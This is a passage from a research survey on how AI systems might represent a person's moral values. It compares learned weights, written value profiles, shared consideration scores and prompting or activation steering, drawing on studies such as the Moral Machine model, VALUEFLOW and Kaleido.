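Another approach is to present people with cases and work out which weights would explain their choices, so that they don't have to put a number on a value such as honesty themselves. Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) did this in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, using answers to the Moral Machine, an online survey about whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Each respondent saw 13 scenarios and chose whether the car should swerve or stay on course in each.

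Kim and colleagues describe each outcome by counting the people with features such as being old, being a doctor or crossing on a red light. An old man adds one to the count for "old" and one to the count for "male". Multiplying each count by a weight and adding up the products gives the outcome's value, u, and the model converts the difference between the two values into a probability:

P(swerve) = 1 / (1 + e^-(u(swerve) - u(stay)))

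If the two options have equal values, the probability of swerving is 50%. If the value of swerving is higher by 2, the probability is 88%. Each value is a weighted sum as before, but with counts in place of relevance and valence. These weights can be negative and don't sum to 1. Each weight applies per person with the feature, so its scale is explicit.

Thirteen yes-or-no answers aren't enough to determine 18 weights. The model therefore treats each respondent as a member of a group, such as a country, and assumes that the members' weights follow a bell curve around the group's mean. It estimates the mean, the spread and the individual weights together, along with the correlations between weights. If people who value infants highly also tend to value pregnant women highly, an answer about an infant helps estimate both weights.

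Kim and colleagues tested the model by fitting it to each person's first eight choices and predicting the other five. They varied the number of respondents from 4 to 128. Predictions improved with more respondents because each one made the estimate of the group more precise. A version that treated respondents as unrelated individuals did not improve with more respondents. The full model also predicted better than versions that gave everyone the same weights, so the differences between people were real enough to improve prediction.

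Borrowing from the group can misrepresent unusual people. When someone's eight answers provide little information about a feature, their estimated weight for it stays close to the group's mean. A person who disagrees with most people in their country about the elderly, but happened to see few scenarios with elderly characters, gets a profile that partly reflects other people's views.

The method also assumes that a weighted sum is the right form. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019) starts from a similar sum for Moral Machine choices, adds moral principles such as a penalty for crossing illegally, and compares the result with a machine learning model that isn't restricted to a sum. If the machine learning model predicts choices much better, people are probably using some rule that the sum leaves out.

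### Profiles written in words

A person's past judgments can also yield a written description of their values instead of numbers. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) introduced these descriptions, called value profiles, which Sorensen later covered in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*. One language model reads some of a person's ratings and describes the values that might explain them. A second model reads the description, but not the ratings, and predicts how the person will rate new items. Sorensen and colleagues trained the second model on half of the raters and tested it on the rest.

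They measured how much each kind of information about a rater improved the predictions, compared with knowing nothing about the rater. The figure of over 70% given earlier means that the written profiles kept over 70% of the improvement from the original ratings on the four largest datasets, not that over 70% of predictions were right. Demographic information usually added little, except in a survey of American political opinions, where party and ideology predicted a great deal.

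Only one of the four datasets concerns moral judgments. Sorensen and colleagues took it from ValuePrism and treated each value, right or duty, rather than each person, as a separate rater. The result therefore shows that a model can recognise a single value, such as individual liberty, from the actions that value supports and opposes. Evidence on how well a written profile captures one person's balance among many values has to come from the other three datasets, which cover political opinions, hate speech and toxic chatbot conversations.

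The profiles seem to affect predictions in the way their wording suggests. Sorensen and colleagues picked pairs of profiles that led to very different predictions and asked Google's Gemini model to match each profile to its prediction. In one pair, about not getting a vaccine, the profile that led to a prediction of 92% "moral" expressed a strong belief in individual liberty. Gemini matched 92% of the pairs correctly on the moral dataset, where guessing would give 50%.

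A written profile avoids questions about scales, but it leaves the second model to determine how to trade values off against each other. For example, "strong belief in individual liberty" doesn't specify how many infections would outweigh that liberty. Sorensen and colleagues also point out that several sets of values could explain the same ratings, in which case the first model may pick one arbitrarily. They suggest letting people edit the profile.

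### A community's recorded preferences

Some communities leave a record of what they like. *PrefPalette* (Li, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) used votes on comments from 45 Reddit communities to predict which of two comments had more net votes. The system uses 19 attributes. Nine concern style, such as politeness and sarcasm, and ten are Schwartz's values.

Li and colleagues had a large language model rewrite comments to have more or less of an attribute, keeping everything else as similar as possible, and used the rewrites to train small models to recognise that attribute. The preference model then learned an attention weight for each attribute in each community. Like the weights in the formula, these are non-negative and sum to 1. The resulting community profiles are plausible. Verbosity has the most weight in the community for questions to historians, and sarcasm has the most in one for stories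 about following orders with bad intent.

PrefPalette predicted 84.9% of the pairs correctly, compared with 83.7% for the best earlier system, which used no attributes. Adding only Schwartz's values gave 84.4%, and adding only the style attributes gave 84.5%. Most of the accuracy therefore comes from the text of the comments and the community's past votes, and the value weights add about one percentage point. On comments from January 2023, which were written after the training data, PrefPalette's accuracy fell to 69.3% and the earlier system's to 68.0%.

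The learned attention values also change from comment to comment, and the published weight for a community is an average over many comments. Because the weights vary, we can't tell whether a new verdict comes from the community's values or from the way the model processed the comment. Li and colleagues add that votes may reflect what is locally popular more than what is desirable. A sarcastic comment can win votes from people who would not call sarcasm good.

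Jang and colleagues (2024) applied the same idea of separate dimensions to individuals. Li and colleagues report that Jang's team split personal preferences into dimensions such as expertise, informativeness and style, trained a model for each, and merged the models to suit a particular user. They also report that the tests used small, synthetic data.

### Whether people give the same answer twice

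All of these methods treat a person's answers as evidence of something lasting. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, checked this by asking people the same questions again. Participants decided which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as expected years of life gained, dependents and time on the waiting list. Each participant made 60 decisions per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the decisions appeared in every session, with the patients and features in a different order each time.

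In the larger of the two studies, the 52 participants were over 99% consistent on three decisions where nearly everyone agreed. On three controversial ones, they departed from their own usual choice 12% to 14% of the time. Forty-seven of the 52 changed at least one answer. Even someone who answered by tossing a coin would depart from their usual choice at most half the time by this measure, so these rates are higher than they may sound.

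Haste doesn't seem to explain the changes, because on the controversial decisions people took longer over the answers that broke with their usual choice. Boerstler and colleagues estimated each participant's weights and used them to compute a total for each patient. The smaller the difference between the two totals, the more often the participant switched (a correlation of 0.54 between difference and consistency).

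They also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions over all possible pairs of patients. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of the pairs, and models of two different people agreed on 73% to 75%. This gap understates how much more people resemble themselves than others, because the models of the same person each used one session's data, while the models of different people used all the sessions and so contained less noise. When Boerstler and colleagues ran the single-session procedure on simulated answers from a perfectly consistent rule, agreement reached only about 88%. The real participants' agreement was 7 to 9 percentage points lower because their answers were inconsistent.

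These samples were small and mostly from the United States, and the participants had nothing at stake. But Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found a similar rate in dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others, where 8% to 20% changed their answer. Boerstler and colleagues also cite evidence that people's answers to the Moral Foundations Questionnaire vary when they retake it.

Close calls, the cases near a person's reversal point, reveal the most about that person's weights, because an easy case would get the same answer under almost any weights. But answers to close calls are also the least stable, which makes it harder to learn weights efficiently. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) examines systems that choose each question based on the previous answers, and concludes that their usefulness depends on how much the answers vary and on the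 assumptions about the person's preferences built into the system.

People can switch answers without their values changing. A person who finds two patients equally deserving may pick either, and do so for stable reasons. Either way, a single exact weight overstates what the answers support. In the example of the lie, suppose someone's answers give honesty a weight of 0.25 in one session and 0.32 in another, with the right to know and loyalty at 0.2 each. The verdict reverses at 0.28, so the two sessions lead to opposite verdicts. The system would do better to keep the whole range and tell the person that the case is too close to call, or to ask again on another day.

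### Why a country's average may describe few of its people

When only a user's country is known, that country's average weights are an obvious substitute for the user's own, and surveys such as the Moral Machine can supply them. Kim and colleagues estimated such an average, and the spread around it, from 99 Danish respondents. The three respondents they show individually have visibly different weights.

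Sorensen and colleagues also found that country was a poor predictor. They looked for a few written profiles that best fitted raters' known answers, then sorted the raters into clusters, one for each profile. On the toxicity data, two clusters predicted new ratings better than grouping raters by country did. With four clusters on the same data, the clusters cut almost evenly across all the demographic groups. On the political survey, four clusters predicted answers better than ideology did, though they largely reproduced the split between liberals and conservatives. The comparison favors the clusters, because the method uses a new rater's own answers to assign them to one. It still suggests that a handful of a person's judgments can predict their other judgments better than their nationality can.

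An average can also describe a point of view that nobody holds. In the earlier group of 100, the average profile gives the lie a total close to zero, which is nearly a tie, while every member's own total is at least eight times as far from zero. Combining people's weights also raises questions of fairness, which are separate from this problem of description.

The problem can arise even when the population isn't split into two camps. If each weight follows a bell curve across the population, as Kim and colleagues assume, about 38% of people are within half a standard deviation of the mean on any one weight. If the weights are also unrelated to one another, about 2% of people are that close to the mean on all of four weights, and about one in 2,000 on all of eight, which is roughly the number of considerations Kaleido lists for a single situation. Correlations between the weights would raise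 these shares, but most people would still differ noticeably from the average in the weight they give at least one consideration.

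## Can people with different values share the same scores?

Reweighting assumes that people agree on which considerations bear on a case, how strongly and in which direction, and differ only in how much weight they give each one. One set of scores can serve everyone if that assumption is right. If people also disagree about the scores, a system that varies only the weights will misdescribe some people's views, even when it gets their verdicts right.

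Changing the weights can make up for some disagreements about scores, just as it can for a change of scale. If a woman thinks the lie to the friend is only half as dishonest as the system's score implies, halving honesty's relative weight gives her own verdict. But the lower weight also applies to every later case, including those where she accepts the system's score for honesty. Changing the weights can't resolve a disagreement about whether a consideration counts for or against an action, because weights are never negative. A weight of zero removes a positive contribution, but no weight can turn it into a negative one.

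### Evidence for shared scores

In many political disputes, people seem to share the same scores but weight them differently. Moral foundations theory, an influential account in psychology, sorts moral concerns into harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. *Partisan Animosity as Blame* summarizes research suggesting that liberals place more weight than conservatives on harm and fairness, and less on the other three. *Moral conformity in a digital world* gives an example: conservatives judge burning a flag much more harshly than liberals do, but both judge kicking a dog about equally wrong. If both sides see burning a flag as disloyal and only one side cares much about loyalty, they can use the same loyalty score with different weights.

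More direct evidence comes from a survey that Sorensen and colleagues ran on ValuePrism, the data behind Kaleido. They collected 31,000 annotations from 613 people in the United States, covering 683 considerations from 100 situations. Participants marked whether they agreed with each consideration and whether a perspective was missing. On average, they agreed 81% of the time. The researchers then compared groups by age, gender, race, politics, sexual orientation, religion, religiosity and education, and found no statistically significant differences after correcting for multiple tests. Before the correction, two of the 32 tests, both about missing perspectives, had p-values below 0.05, but one or two would be expected by chance.

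Failing to find a difference is not the same as finding agreement, however. Liberals agreed with 82.6% of the considerations and conservatives with 80.0%. Taking the published standard errors at face value, the true gap could be anything from about 17 points in that direction to 11 in the other. (Those errors match the formula for one yes-or-no answer per person, and each person gave about 50, so the real uncertainty is probably smaller.)

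Two groups can also reject different items at the same overall rate. In a survey situation about helping a fugitive in Pennsylvania in 1851, 16 of 17 liberals agreed that the duty to protect life includes giving a fugitive food and shelter, compared with 7 of 17 conservatives. A gap this wide would arise by chance on about 1 in 400 items, so one or two would be expected among the survey's 683 items even if the groups didn't differ. This example therefore can't establish that they do.

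Reweighting also requires agreement between individuals, not just between group averages. Each situation had about seven considerations. If a participant's agreement with each one were independent of the others, they would accept all seven only about 23% of the time. Sorensen and colleagues also didn't ask anyone for a relevance or valence score. In a situation where Somali pirates ransom a ship to feed their families, only 24% agreed with an item that described the pirates as pursuing what they see as a just cause. The other 76% probably thought justice counted against the pirates, rather than that it was irrelevant.

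### Disputes about who is harmed

Research on perceived harm suggests that disagreements of this kind are common. *Making Sense of Moral Disagreement*, an article from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, describes Schein and Gray's theory that people judge an act by comparing it with a mental template of harm, in which one person acts intentionally and another suffers. Murder fits the template so well that everyone condemns it quickly. When the harm is ambiguous, people perceive it differently and reach different judgments.

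Two people can care equally about harm and still disagree about what causes it. *Health Behaviors Are Moralized When Perceived to Cause Harm* notes that supporters of vaccination argue that it prevents diseases such as measles, while opponents argue, wrongly, that it causes autism in children. Similarly, people who morally oppose obesity point to the suffering that excess weight causes, while the body positivity movement says that the real harm comes from stigma. A system that gives each case a single harm score would have to adopt one side's view of what is harmful.

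Womick, Kubin and colleagues, in *Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims*, argue that political disagreement about morality centres on who is especially vulnerable to harm and mistreatment. Their twelve studies had more than 6,000 participants in total, according to the University at Buffalo (2026). People's assumptions about vulnerability predicted their moral judgments, implicit attitudes and charitable behaviour, and changing those assumptions experimentally changed their moral evaluations. The assumptions usually explained the link between ideology and moral judgment better than moral foundations did. The researchers group possible victims into four clusters: the Environment, the Othered, the Powerful and the Divine. Liberals tend to divide the world into vulnerable groups and invulnerable oppressors, whereas conservatives see vulnerability as more individual and evenly spread.

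In a scoring system, much of this would appear as different scores. Two people asked about an aggressive police tactic might give the same weight to protecting the vulnerable but disagree about whether the residents or the officers need protection. The consideration would count against the tactic for one and in favor of it for the other. Goya-Tocchetto, one of the study's authors, says in a University at Buffalo article that people's underlying values "aren't that different to begin with". If so, a profile that used a low weight on harm to explain conservative verdicts would misdescribe many conservatives.

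Weights may still explain part of the disagreement, since "usually better" leaves some cases where moral foundations explain more. A verdict alone doesn't show which explanation is right, because the formula multiplies weights by scores, so a low weight on harm can give the same product as a low harm score. *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)* criticizes the theory behind this research for defining moral situations by fixed conditions (an intentional agent and a suffering victim) when decades of research show that people's categories shift with context. But if that objection is correct, fixed scores are even harder to defend, because people could disagree about what counts as harm as well as about who suffers it.

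### The right verdict for the wrong reason

The lie to the friend shows what happens when two people share weights but not scores. Nora is the person from the first example who counts the friend's well-being double, with a weight of 0.4 for it and 0.2 for each of the other considerations. She accepts the scores used so far, so her total is +0.108. Tom has the same weights, but he expects the friend to find out and feel humiliated, so he scores the valence of well-being as -0.7 instead of +0.7, which makes its contribution -0.63. His total is:

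(0.2 × -0.72) + (0.4 × -0.63) + (0.2 × -0.30) + (0.2 × 0.30) = -0.396

Nora finds the lie acceptable and Tom doesn't, although they care about the same things to the same degree. A system that used Nora's scores for everyone could still reproduce Tom's total by changing his weights. With the right to know and loyalty weighted at 0.2 each, it would have to raise honesty to 0.57 and cut well-being to 0.03. Those weights would imply that Tom hardly cares about his friend. A weight of -0.4 on well-being would also give the right total, but it would imply that Tom wants his friend to suffer.

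The error reverses the verdict in the next case. Suppose Tom is considering lying to his employer so that he can drive the friend to hospital. Honesty scores -0.60, well-being scores +0.80, and no other consideration applies. Tom agrees with these scores. His real weights give a total of +0.20, which favors going, but the fitted profile gives -0.32, which counts against it.

Some disputes about scores are about facts. Tom and Nora disagree largely over a prediction about the friend, and someone who knows the friend well might settle it. The claim that vaccines cause autism is false, and a system shouldn't change its harm score because a user believes it. Bench-Capon's requirement that every audience rank fact first has the same purpose. Other disputes would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts, such as the dispute over whether a member of a powerful group can be a victim in the morally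 important sense.

### Scores that depend on the model

Even when people agree about a case, different language models can give it different scores. Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that modelled the Moral Machine answers, measured these differences in *VALUEFLOW* while studying how to steer models toward chosen values. For each of Schwartz's values, they sampled 10,000 texts and had several models rate how strongly each text supported or opposed the value, from -10 to +10.

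The team compared these direct ratings with scores from rankings. To build its main database, it mostly showed a model two texts at a time and asked which one supported the value more. It compared each text about 30 times with randomly chosen others, then found the scores that best explained all the choices, using the same formula that gives the probability of swerving in the Moral Machine model. Finally, it rescaled the scores to run from -10 to +10. Ranking did better than direct rating on all six measures.

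| Measure | Direct rating | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Items whose sign changed between models | 48% | 29% |
| Average variance between models | 12.6 | 2.1 |
| Average gap between highest and lowest model | 7.1 | 2.8 |
| Average change when the prompt was reworded | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Sign agrees with human labels | 82.5% | 86.8% |
| Order of two texts agrees with human labels | 77.4% | 84.2% |

The human labels came from an existing dataset, ValueNet. In a separate check with 25 evaluators, the finished scores differed from people's own ratings by 1.4 points on average, while direct ratings from four models differed by 2.1 to 4.2. Even with ranking, the models disagreed about direction on more than a quarter of the items. The items were short texts, not moral cases with a list of considerations, so the rates for a system like Kaleido could be higher or lower.

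Differences of this size can decide a close case. On a scale from -1 to +1, the average gap of 7.1 points becomes 0.71. If a system switched to a scoring model that lowered the valence for the friend's well-being by half that gap, from 0.7 to about 0.35, Nora's total would fall from +0.108 to -0.02 and her verdict would reverse. Lowering the valence by half the smaller gap found for ranking would leave her total at +0.06. The person in the earlier example who gave honesty a weight of 0.4 would keep the same verdict even if the valence for well-being rose to +1. A system that always used the same scoring model would give consistent answers, but Nora would never learn that her verdict depended on which model the designers had picked.

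Ranking also leaves two problems for anyone who wants to add up the scores. Comparing texts shows which one supports a value more, but not where support ends and opposition begins. Kim and colleagues set zero at the average score of the texts in the pool. They balanced supporting and opposing texts, and asked people to review any score that at least two of seven models had flagged as implausible. Still, if the pool had contained more opposing texts, the same text would have scored higher, and its sign might have changed. They also fitted the scores for each value separately, and they caution that scores are not comparable across values. A weight determines how much a point on one scale counts relative to a point on another, so people would have to set their weights with these particular scales in mind.

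### Considerations that never reach the list

A profile can't give weight to a consideration that the system never listed. Imagine a woman who weighs the four listed considerations in the same proportions as Nora, but gives 30% of her total weight to a religious duty never to speak falsely. Kaleido might remove this duty as a near-duplicate of honesty, although to her it is a separate matter. If its contribution is -0.8, her real total is:

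(0.7 × 0.108) + (0.3 × -0.8) = -0.164

Without the duty, the system rescales the woman's other weights to sum to 1 and returns +0.108, the same result as Nora's. She rejects this verdict, but she can't express her reason by adjusting the four weights.

Estimates of how often a relevant consideration is missing vary widely. When Sorensen and colleagues asked crowdworkers to add anything that ValuePrism had missed, the workers suggested something 0.35% of the time. In the survey of 613 people, participants reported a missing perspective 30% of the time. The 30% figure is probably too high, because many participants wrote only "Yes" or gave answers such as "do what is correct", which don't fit a list of values, rights and duties. Thinking of a missing consideration is hard, so 0.35% is probably too low. Sorensen and colleagues also found 40 of the 41 rights they looked for from the Universal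 Declaration of Human Rights. The data therefore covers familiar rights well, and gaps are more likely among less common views. Because Kaleido's relevance score is close to an estimate of what GPT-4 would have mentioned, a consideration that matters only to a small community could easily fall below the cut-off.

The length of the list is also a design choice. Sorensen and colleagues asked people to compare each of three versions of Kaleido with GPT-4. On coverage, the version that listed an average of 5 considerations won 27% of the time, the standard version with about 8 won 65% of the time, and the version with about 11 won 86% of the time.

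Kim and colleagues observe that most theories and datasets of values lean toward Western ideas. To show how a designer could extend them, they collected posts from a Buddhist community on Reddit, used a language model to extract values such as non-attachment and impermanence, and built scores for those values. Such a list may suit a Buddhist user better than Schwartz's ten values, though Reddit users may not be typical of Buddhists elsewhere. It also makes profiles harder to compare, because a weight on non-attachment has no counterpart in a profile built on Schwartz's list.

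Models can also misjudge how important a stated detail is. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, added details to moral dilemmas and tested 22 models. Most became 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break a moral rule, and for most models, details about consequences had the strongest effect. In a survey of 132 people, details about personal ties, such as the hostages being family, had the strongest effect. A scoring model with the same tendency as the tested models would score loyalty to family too low, whatever weight the user placed on it.

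### Letting the scores differ

One response is to keep a separate set of scores for each group, so that liberals and conservatives, for example, start from different assumptions about who is vulnerable. This has the same weakness as using a country's average weights, since a conservative who sees vulnerability as most liberals do would get the wrong scores. It also makes it harder to explain why two people disagree. Tom's total is -0.396, while the person who gives honesty 0.4 and accepts the shared scores has a total of -0.162. If we switch from that person's weights to Tom's and then switch the scores, the weights account for +0.27 of the difference and the scores for -0.504. If we switch the scores first, they account for -0.252 and the weights for +0.018. The total difference is -0.234 either way, but how much of it comes from the two people's values depends on which we switch first.

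Users could instead edit the scores themselves. Tom would change the sign for well-being and keep the weights that describe him. But editing lets people reach any verdict they like, including by entering false claims, and with eight considerations they would have 16 scores to check in every case. To keep comparisons possible, the system could always show two verdicts, one from Tom's weights with the shared scores (+0.108) and one with his edit (-0.396). The edit would then account for the entire gap between them. To save effort, a designer could ask users once about general assumptions, such as who is vulnerable, and derive scores from the answers. Those answers might not be stable, because Womick and colleagues were able to shift such assumptions in experiments, and the wording of the question might also shift them.

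A third option is to replace each score with a range. If the valence of well-being can be anything from -0.7 to +0.7, the total for the person who puts honesty first is between -0.414 and -0.162, so the lie is unacceptable across the whole range. Everyone still shares the same scores, and that verdict can be compared with other people's. For Nora and Tom, the total runs from -0.396 to +0.108, so the system can't give either of them a verdict. "Undecided" is the right result if the range reflects disagreement between scoring models. But Nora and Tom are each sure of their own view, so for them it would be better for the system to accept an edit than to report that the case is undecided.

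## Does weighting the scores follow a person's values more closely than a prompt does?

Suppose Nora accepts the shared scores and has settled on her weights. A designer can put those weights into the formula, or write them into a prompt and let a language model reach the verdict. The formula always applies every weight, but whether it follows Nora's values more closely depends on which of three possible meanings "follow" has.

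*Control accuracy* is how closely the change in the output matches the change the stated profile calls for. If Nora moves 0.1 of weight from her friend's well-being to honesty, her total should fall by 0.135, from +0.108 to -0.027, and the lie should become narrowly unacceptable. *Match to the person* is whether the verdict is the one Nora herself would give. *Explanatory faithfulness* is whether the reasons and weights shown are the ones that produced the verdict.

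A system can follow a person's values well in one sense and badly in another. The weights fitted to Tom's verdict on the lie gave the wrong answer about driving his friend to hospital, although the formula applied them exactly both times. A prompted model could correctly predict Nora's verdicts from what most people think, and then describe them as the result of her weights. Most experiments have measured control accuracy.

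### Scoring the answers or choosing one

Adams and colleagues came closest to a direct comparison when they tested their target-matching system against prompting. Their system picks an answer by a fixed calculation from a model's scores. With prompting, the same model reads a description of the target and picks an answer itself.

The first set of questions came from the Moral Integrity Corpus, which pairs moral questions from Reddit with chatbot answers. One question is whether it is better to end a relationship amicably or to burn your bridges. Three crowdworkers had linked each answer to a rule of thumb, noted which of six moral foundations the rule involved (care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority or sanctity), and marked whether the answer agreed with the rule. Adams and colleagues counted agreement as +1, disagreement as -1 and everything else as 0. They then added up the three results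 and rescaled the sum to between 0 and 1. Each label therefore resembles a contribution, with 0.5 meaning no effect either way.

The second set, HelpSteer2, contains pairs of chatbot answers that people rated for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. It is more about people's preferences for responses than about their moral values.

A choice counted as correct if the chosen answer's human labels were closer to the target than the other answers' labels were. The table shows average accuracy for two sizes of Meta's Llama model, over 60 targets for the moral questions and 50 for the response preferences.

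| Questions | Model | Prompt | Scores and fixed calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral choices | Llama, 3 billion parameters | 55.1% | 58.1% |
| Moral choices | Llama, 70 billion parameters | 54.8% | 58.9% |
| Response preferences | Llama, 3 billion parameters | 52.0% | 59.0% |
| Response preferences | Llama, 70 billion parameters | 57.2% | 68.4% |

Random choices would be right half the time on HelpSteer2, which offers two answers to each request, and half the time or slightly less on the moral questions, which each have at least two answers. Scoring beat prompting in every row, but it was still wrong on about four in ten moral questions. The larger model raised the accuracy of scoring by 9.4 points on response preferences and 0.8 points on moral choices. The labels may be part of the reason, since three people with different rules of thumb in mind will often produce a noisy label.

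Adams and colleagues consider the differences statistically significant because they averaged over many targets. But all the targets use the same 336 moral questions, so the results aren't independent, and the 4.1-point gap on moral choices is less certain than it would be if they were.

Both methods did better when the target covered fewer attributes. With all five response attributes in the target, prompting did no better than chance, while scoring stayed above it.

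### Low targets and low weights

Prompting worked especially poorly when the target was 0 on every attribute. Even without a target, the models tended to pick answers that scored high on the moral foundations and on helpfulness, which Adams and colleagues attribute to their training. Describing a low target in the prompt didn't fully overcome this tendency. Scoring was about equally accurate for high and low targets, because the model only had to estimate how caring each answer was, and the answer was then selected by calculation.

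However, a low target is different from a low weight. In an example from the study, the amicable break-up scores 0.83 for care and burning all bridges scores 0. A target of 0 for care selects burning all bridges, while a weight of 0 removes care from the decision. Someone who cares little about authority usually wants it not to count, rather than wanting the most defiant answer. Prompts might handle a request to ignore a value better than they handled low targets.

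We can't tell from the experiment, because it used target levels throughout. Adams and colleagues leave importance weights to future work. Target levels and importance weights lead to the same choice when the target is a single attribute set to 1, because the answer nearest the target is then also the one that scores highest on that attribute. With several attributes, they can lead to different choices, as in the half-truth example.

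### Why the scorer matters

The design of the test also favors scoring. Adams and colleagues defined the correct answer by applying their distance formula to the human labels. The scoring method applies the same formula to the model's estimates of those labels, so it would always be right if the estimates were perfect. The prompt describes the target in words without stating the formula, so a model could choose sensibly by another standard and still be marked wrong.

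Even with this advantage, the calculation achieved little when the scores were poor. The researchers also tried Kaleido as the scorer. They computed each score by adding Kaleido's probability that an answer supports a value to half its probability of "either". The calculation then did about as well as prompting, and only slightly better than chance. This version left out Kaleido's relevance scores. Kaleido was also given no examples of how the crowdworkers had labelled similar questions, whereas the winning scorer was given five for each question.

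Those examples explain only part of the winning scorer's lead. With two small models, scoring was 53% to 56% accurate without examples and 55% to 56% with them, averaged over all possible targets. Adams and colleagues also added examples of correct choices to the prompt, but this didn't help, and prompting stayed between 48% and 54% accurate on a smaller sample of targets. The comparison is rough because the targets differ, but it suggests that these models were better at estimating one attribute at a time than at choosing an answer to fit a whole profile.

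Weighting stored scores also saves time when there are many targets. Once a model has scored the answers to a moral question, the calculation can apply any of the 117,649 targets in the study without running the model again. Prompting needs a new run for each target, so Adams and colleagues could test it only on a sample. Scoring takes longer at the start. With the smaller Llama, it took 221 seconds per moral question, compared with 11 seconds for a prompt, so it becomes faster overall after about 20 targets.

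A designer can reuse the scores for new profiles, but not always after adding an answer. The model rated all the answers to a question side by side, which was slightly more accurate than rating each one separately. A new answer might therefore change the existing scores, and the model would have to rate the whole set again.

### Two weights in a prompt

*Where Paths Split* tests importance weights directly, but only for utilitarianism and deontology. It compares its activation method with stating the same weights in a prompt.

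The activation method first finds layers where the processing related to utilitarian and deontological reasoning shares some components and then splits into separate branches. It runs the model twice, suppressing a different branch each time, and records the internal states. Comparing the two sets of states gives two directions for each selected layer, one associated with each theory.

The calibration step then uses these directions at every word the model writes. The method measures how far the current state points in each direction, which gives two numbers, s(U) for utilitarianism and s(D) for deontology. The requested weights determine how far apart the numbers should be:

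s(U) - s(D) = ln(weight of utilitarianism / weight of deontology)

With equal weights, the difference should be 0. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, it should be ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85, which the formula that gave the probability of swerving in the Moral Machine model converts back to 70%. If the difference is currently 0.25, the method makes the smallest edit to the state that raises it by 0.60. This edit makes the numbers inside the layer match the weights exactly, but later layers can change its effect, so the researchers also had to measure the output.

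The researchers gave the model 495 everyday dilemmas from Reddit. For each one, the model judged whether the narrator's behaviour was acceptable and gave a one-sentence reason, which had to begin by naming one of the two theories. The researchers measured how likely the model was to name utilitarianism and compared the average with the requested weight. The table gives the results for Llama-2-7B.

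| Requested weight of utilitarianism | Result with the prompt | Result with the activation method |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 99% |
| 80% | 99% | 83% |
| 60% | 76% | 62% |
| 50% | 37% | 51% |
| 40% | 10% | 41% |
| 20% | 0% | 17% |
| 0% | 0% | 1% |

With the prompt, the model nearly always named the theory with more weight, and only weights close to the middle produced a mixture. The prompt's largest error was 30 points, at a requested weight of 40%. The activation method stayed within 5 points of the requested weight at all eleven weights tested.

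Its results were less consistent on the other two models. On Vicuna, it missed by up to 14 points, compared with 39 for the prompt, and it needed an extra step because it otherwise couldn't distinguish weights above one half from those below. On Yi-1.5, it missed by up to 20 points. All three models have only 6 or 7 billion parameters and date from 2023 and 2024.

The prompt also told the model to settle close cases in favor of the theory with more weight. Following this instruction would move the model toward that theory more sharply than the weights alone suggest, so part of the prompt's error comes from its wording. The measure also gives the weights an unusual meaning. A weight of 0.7 for utilitarianism and 0.3 for the other theory means that the model should name utilitarianism with a probability of 70%, whereas in a weighted sum both theories would count in every case.

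In a second test, the activation method steered a choice between two general principles, one that protects individual rights whatever the outcome and one that maximises welfare. The share of choices for the welfare principle stayed within 10 points of the requested weight. Choosing a principle is closer to making a decision than naming a theory is, but the test didn't involve judging a specific case.

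### Several values in one prompt

A real profile usually contains more than two values. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim and colleagues asked ten models to answer 500 questions as a person who strongly values, slightly values, slightly rejects or strongly rejects a given value. They tested 32 values this way. A judge model scored each response by ranking it against reference texts with known scores, and the researchers compared that score with the score of the model's ordinary response.

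The same instruction affected some models much more than others. Grok-4, Gemma 3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4 shifted the most in both directions, though Gemma 3's result calls for caution because it was also the judge. Phi-4 and Claude 4 Sonnet shifted the least, especially when the prompt told them to reject a value. For example, their responses on benevolence stayed close to normal even when they were told to reject it strongly. GPT-4.1 and the other three models fell in between.

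The effects also differed between values. Conformity hardly changed in either direction. Prompts for more hedonism raised it, but it was hard to lower. Security mostly fell, because the models' ordinary responses already supported it so strongly that it had little room to rise. Replacing the labels with sample texts that expressed the value at the desired strength made the extreme shifts smaller but didn't change which models were easier to steer.

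When the prompt set levels for two related values, the responses roughly reflected the requested proportions, but opposed values interfered with each other. For example, models told to strongly reject both conformity and hedonism often moved sharply away from one but only slightly away from the other, or even toward it.

When a prompt listed five values, the most strongly valued one largely determined the result. Each prompt listed one value to support strongly, two to support slightly, one to reject slightly and one to reject strongly. Support for the rejected values usually weakened but did not turn into opposition. For example, strong universalism (concern for the welfare of all people) kept benevolence (concern for people close to you) near neutral, even though benevolence was listed as strongly rejected. Conformity could fall under strong universalism even when it was listed as slightly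 supported.

Some of this interference may be unavoidable in a written response. Text that expresses deep concern for all people will usually also sound benevolent, regardless of the prompt. A weighted sum avoids this problem because changing the weights doesn't change the scores.

A model that gives too much influence to the strongest value could reach a different verdict from the weighted sum. With loyalty at 0.28 and the other three considerations at 0.24 each, the weighted sum narrowly opposes the lie. A model that mostly followed loyalty would approve of it, as a strict ranking does, even though the prompt included the other weights.

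Kim and colleagues also tried steering methods without prompts, including activation steering, and found that these gave only limited control. The calibration in *Where Paths Split* may therefore depend on its specific method or on having only two theories to balance.

### Finding the relevant part of a profile

Another difficulty is that most of a detailed profile is irrelevant to any one question. In *EVALUESTEER*, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) built profiles from real people's answers to the World Values Survey, an international survey of social and moral attitudes. Each profile contained about 200 statements about values and four preferences about style, such as a warm or a cold tone. They gave a model a profile and asked it which of two responses the user would prefer.

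Ghate and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4.1 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. With the full profile, the best model was right less than 75% of the time, where chance is 50%. With only the relevant value and style preferences, the best accuracy was over 99%. The second figure is high partly because they kept only questions that GPT-4.1 had answered perfectly under that condition. The drop is still informative because the questions were the same and only the amount of irrelevant material changed.

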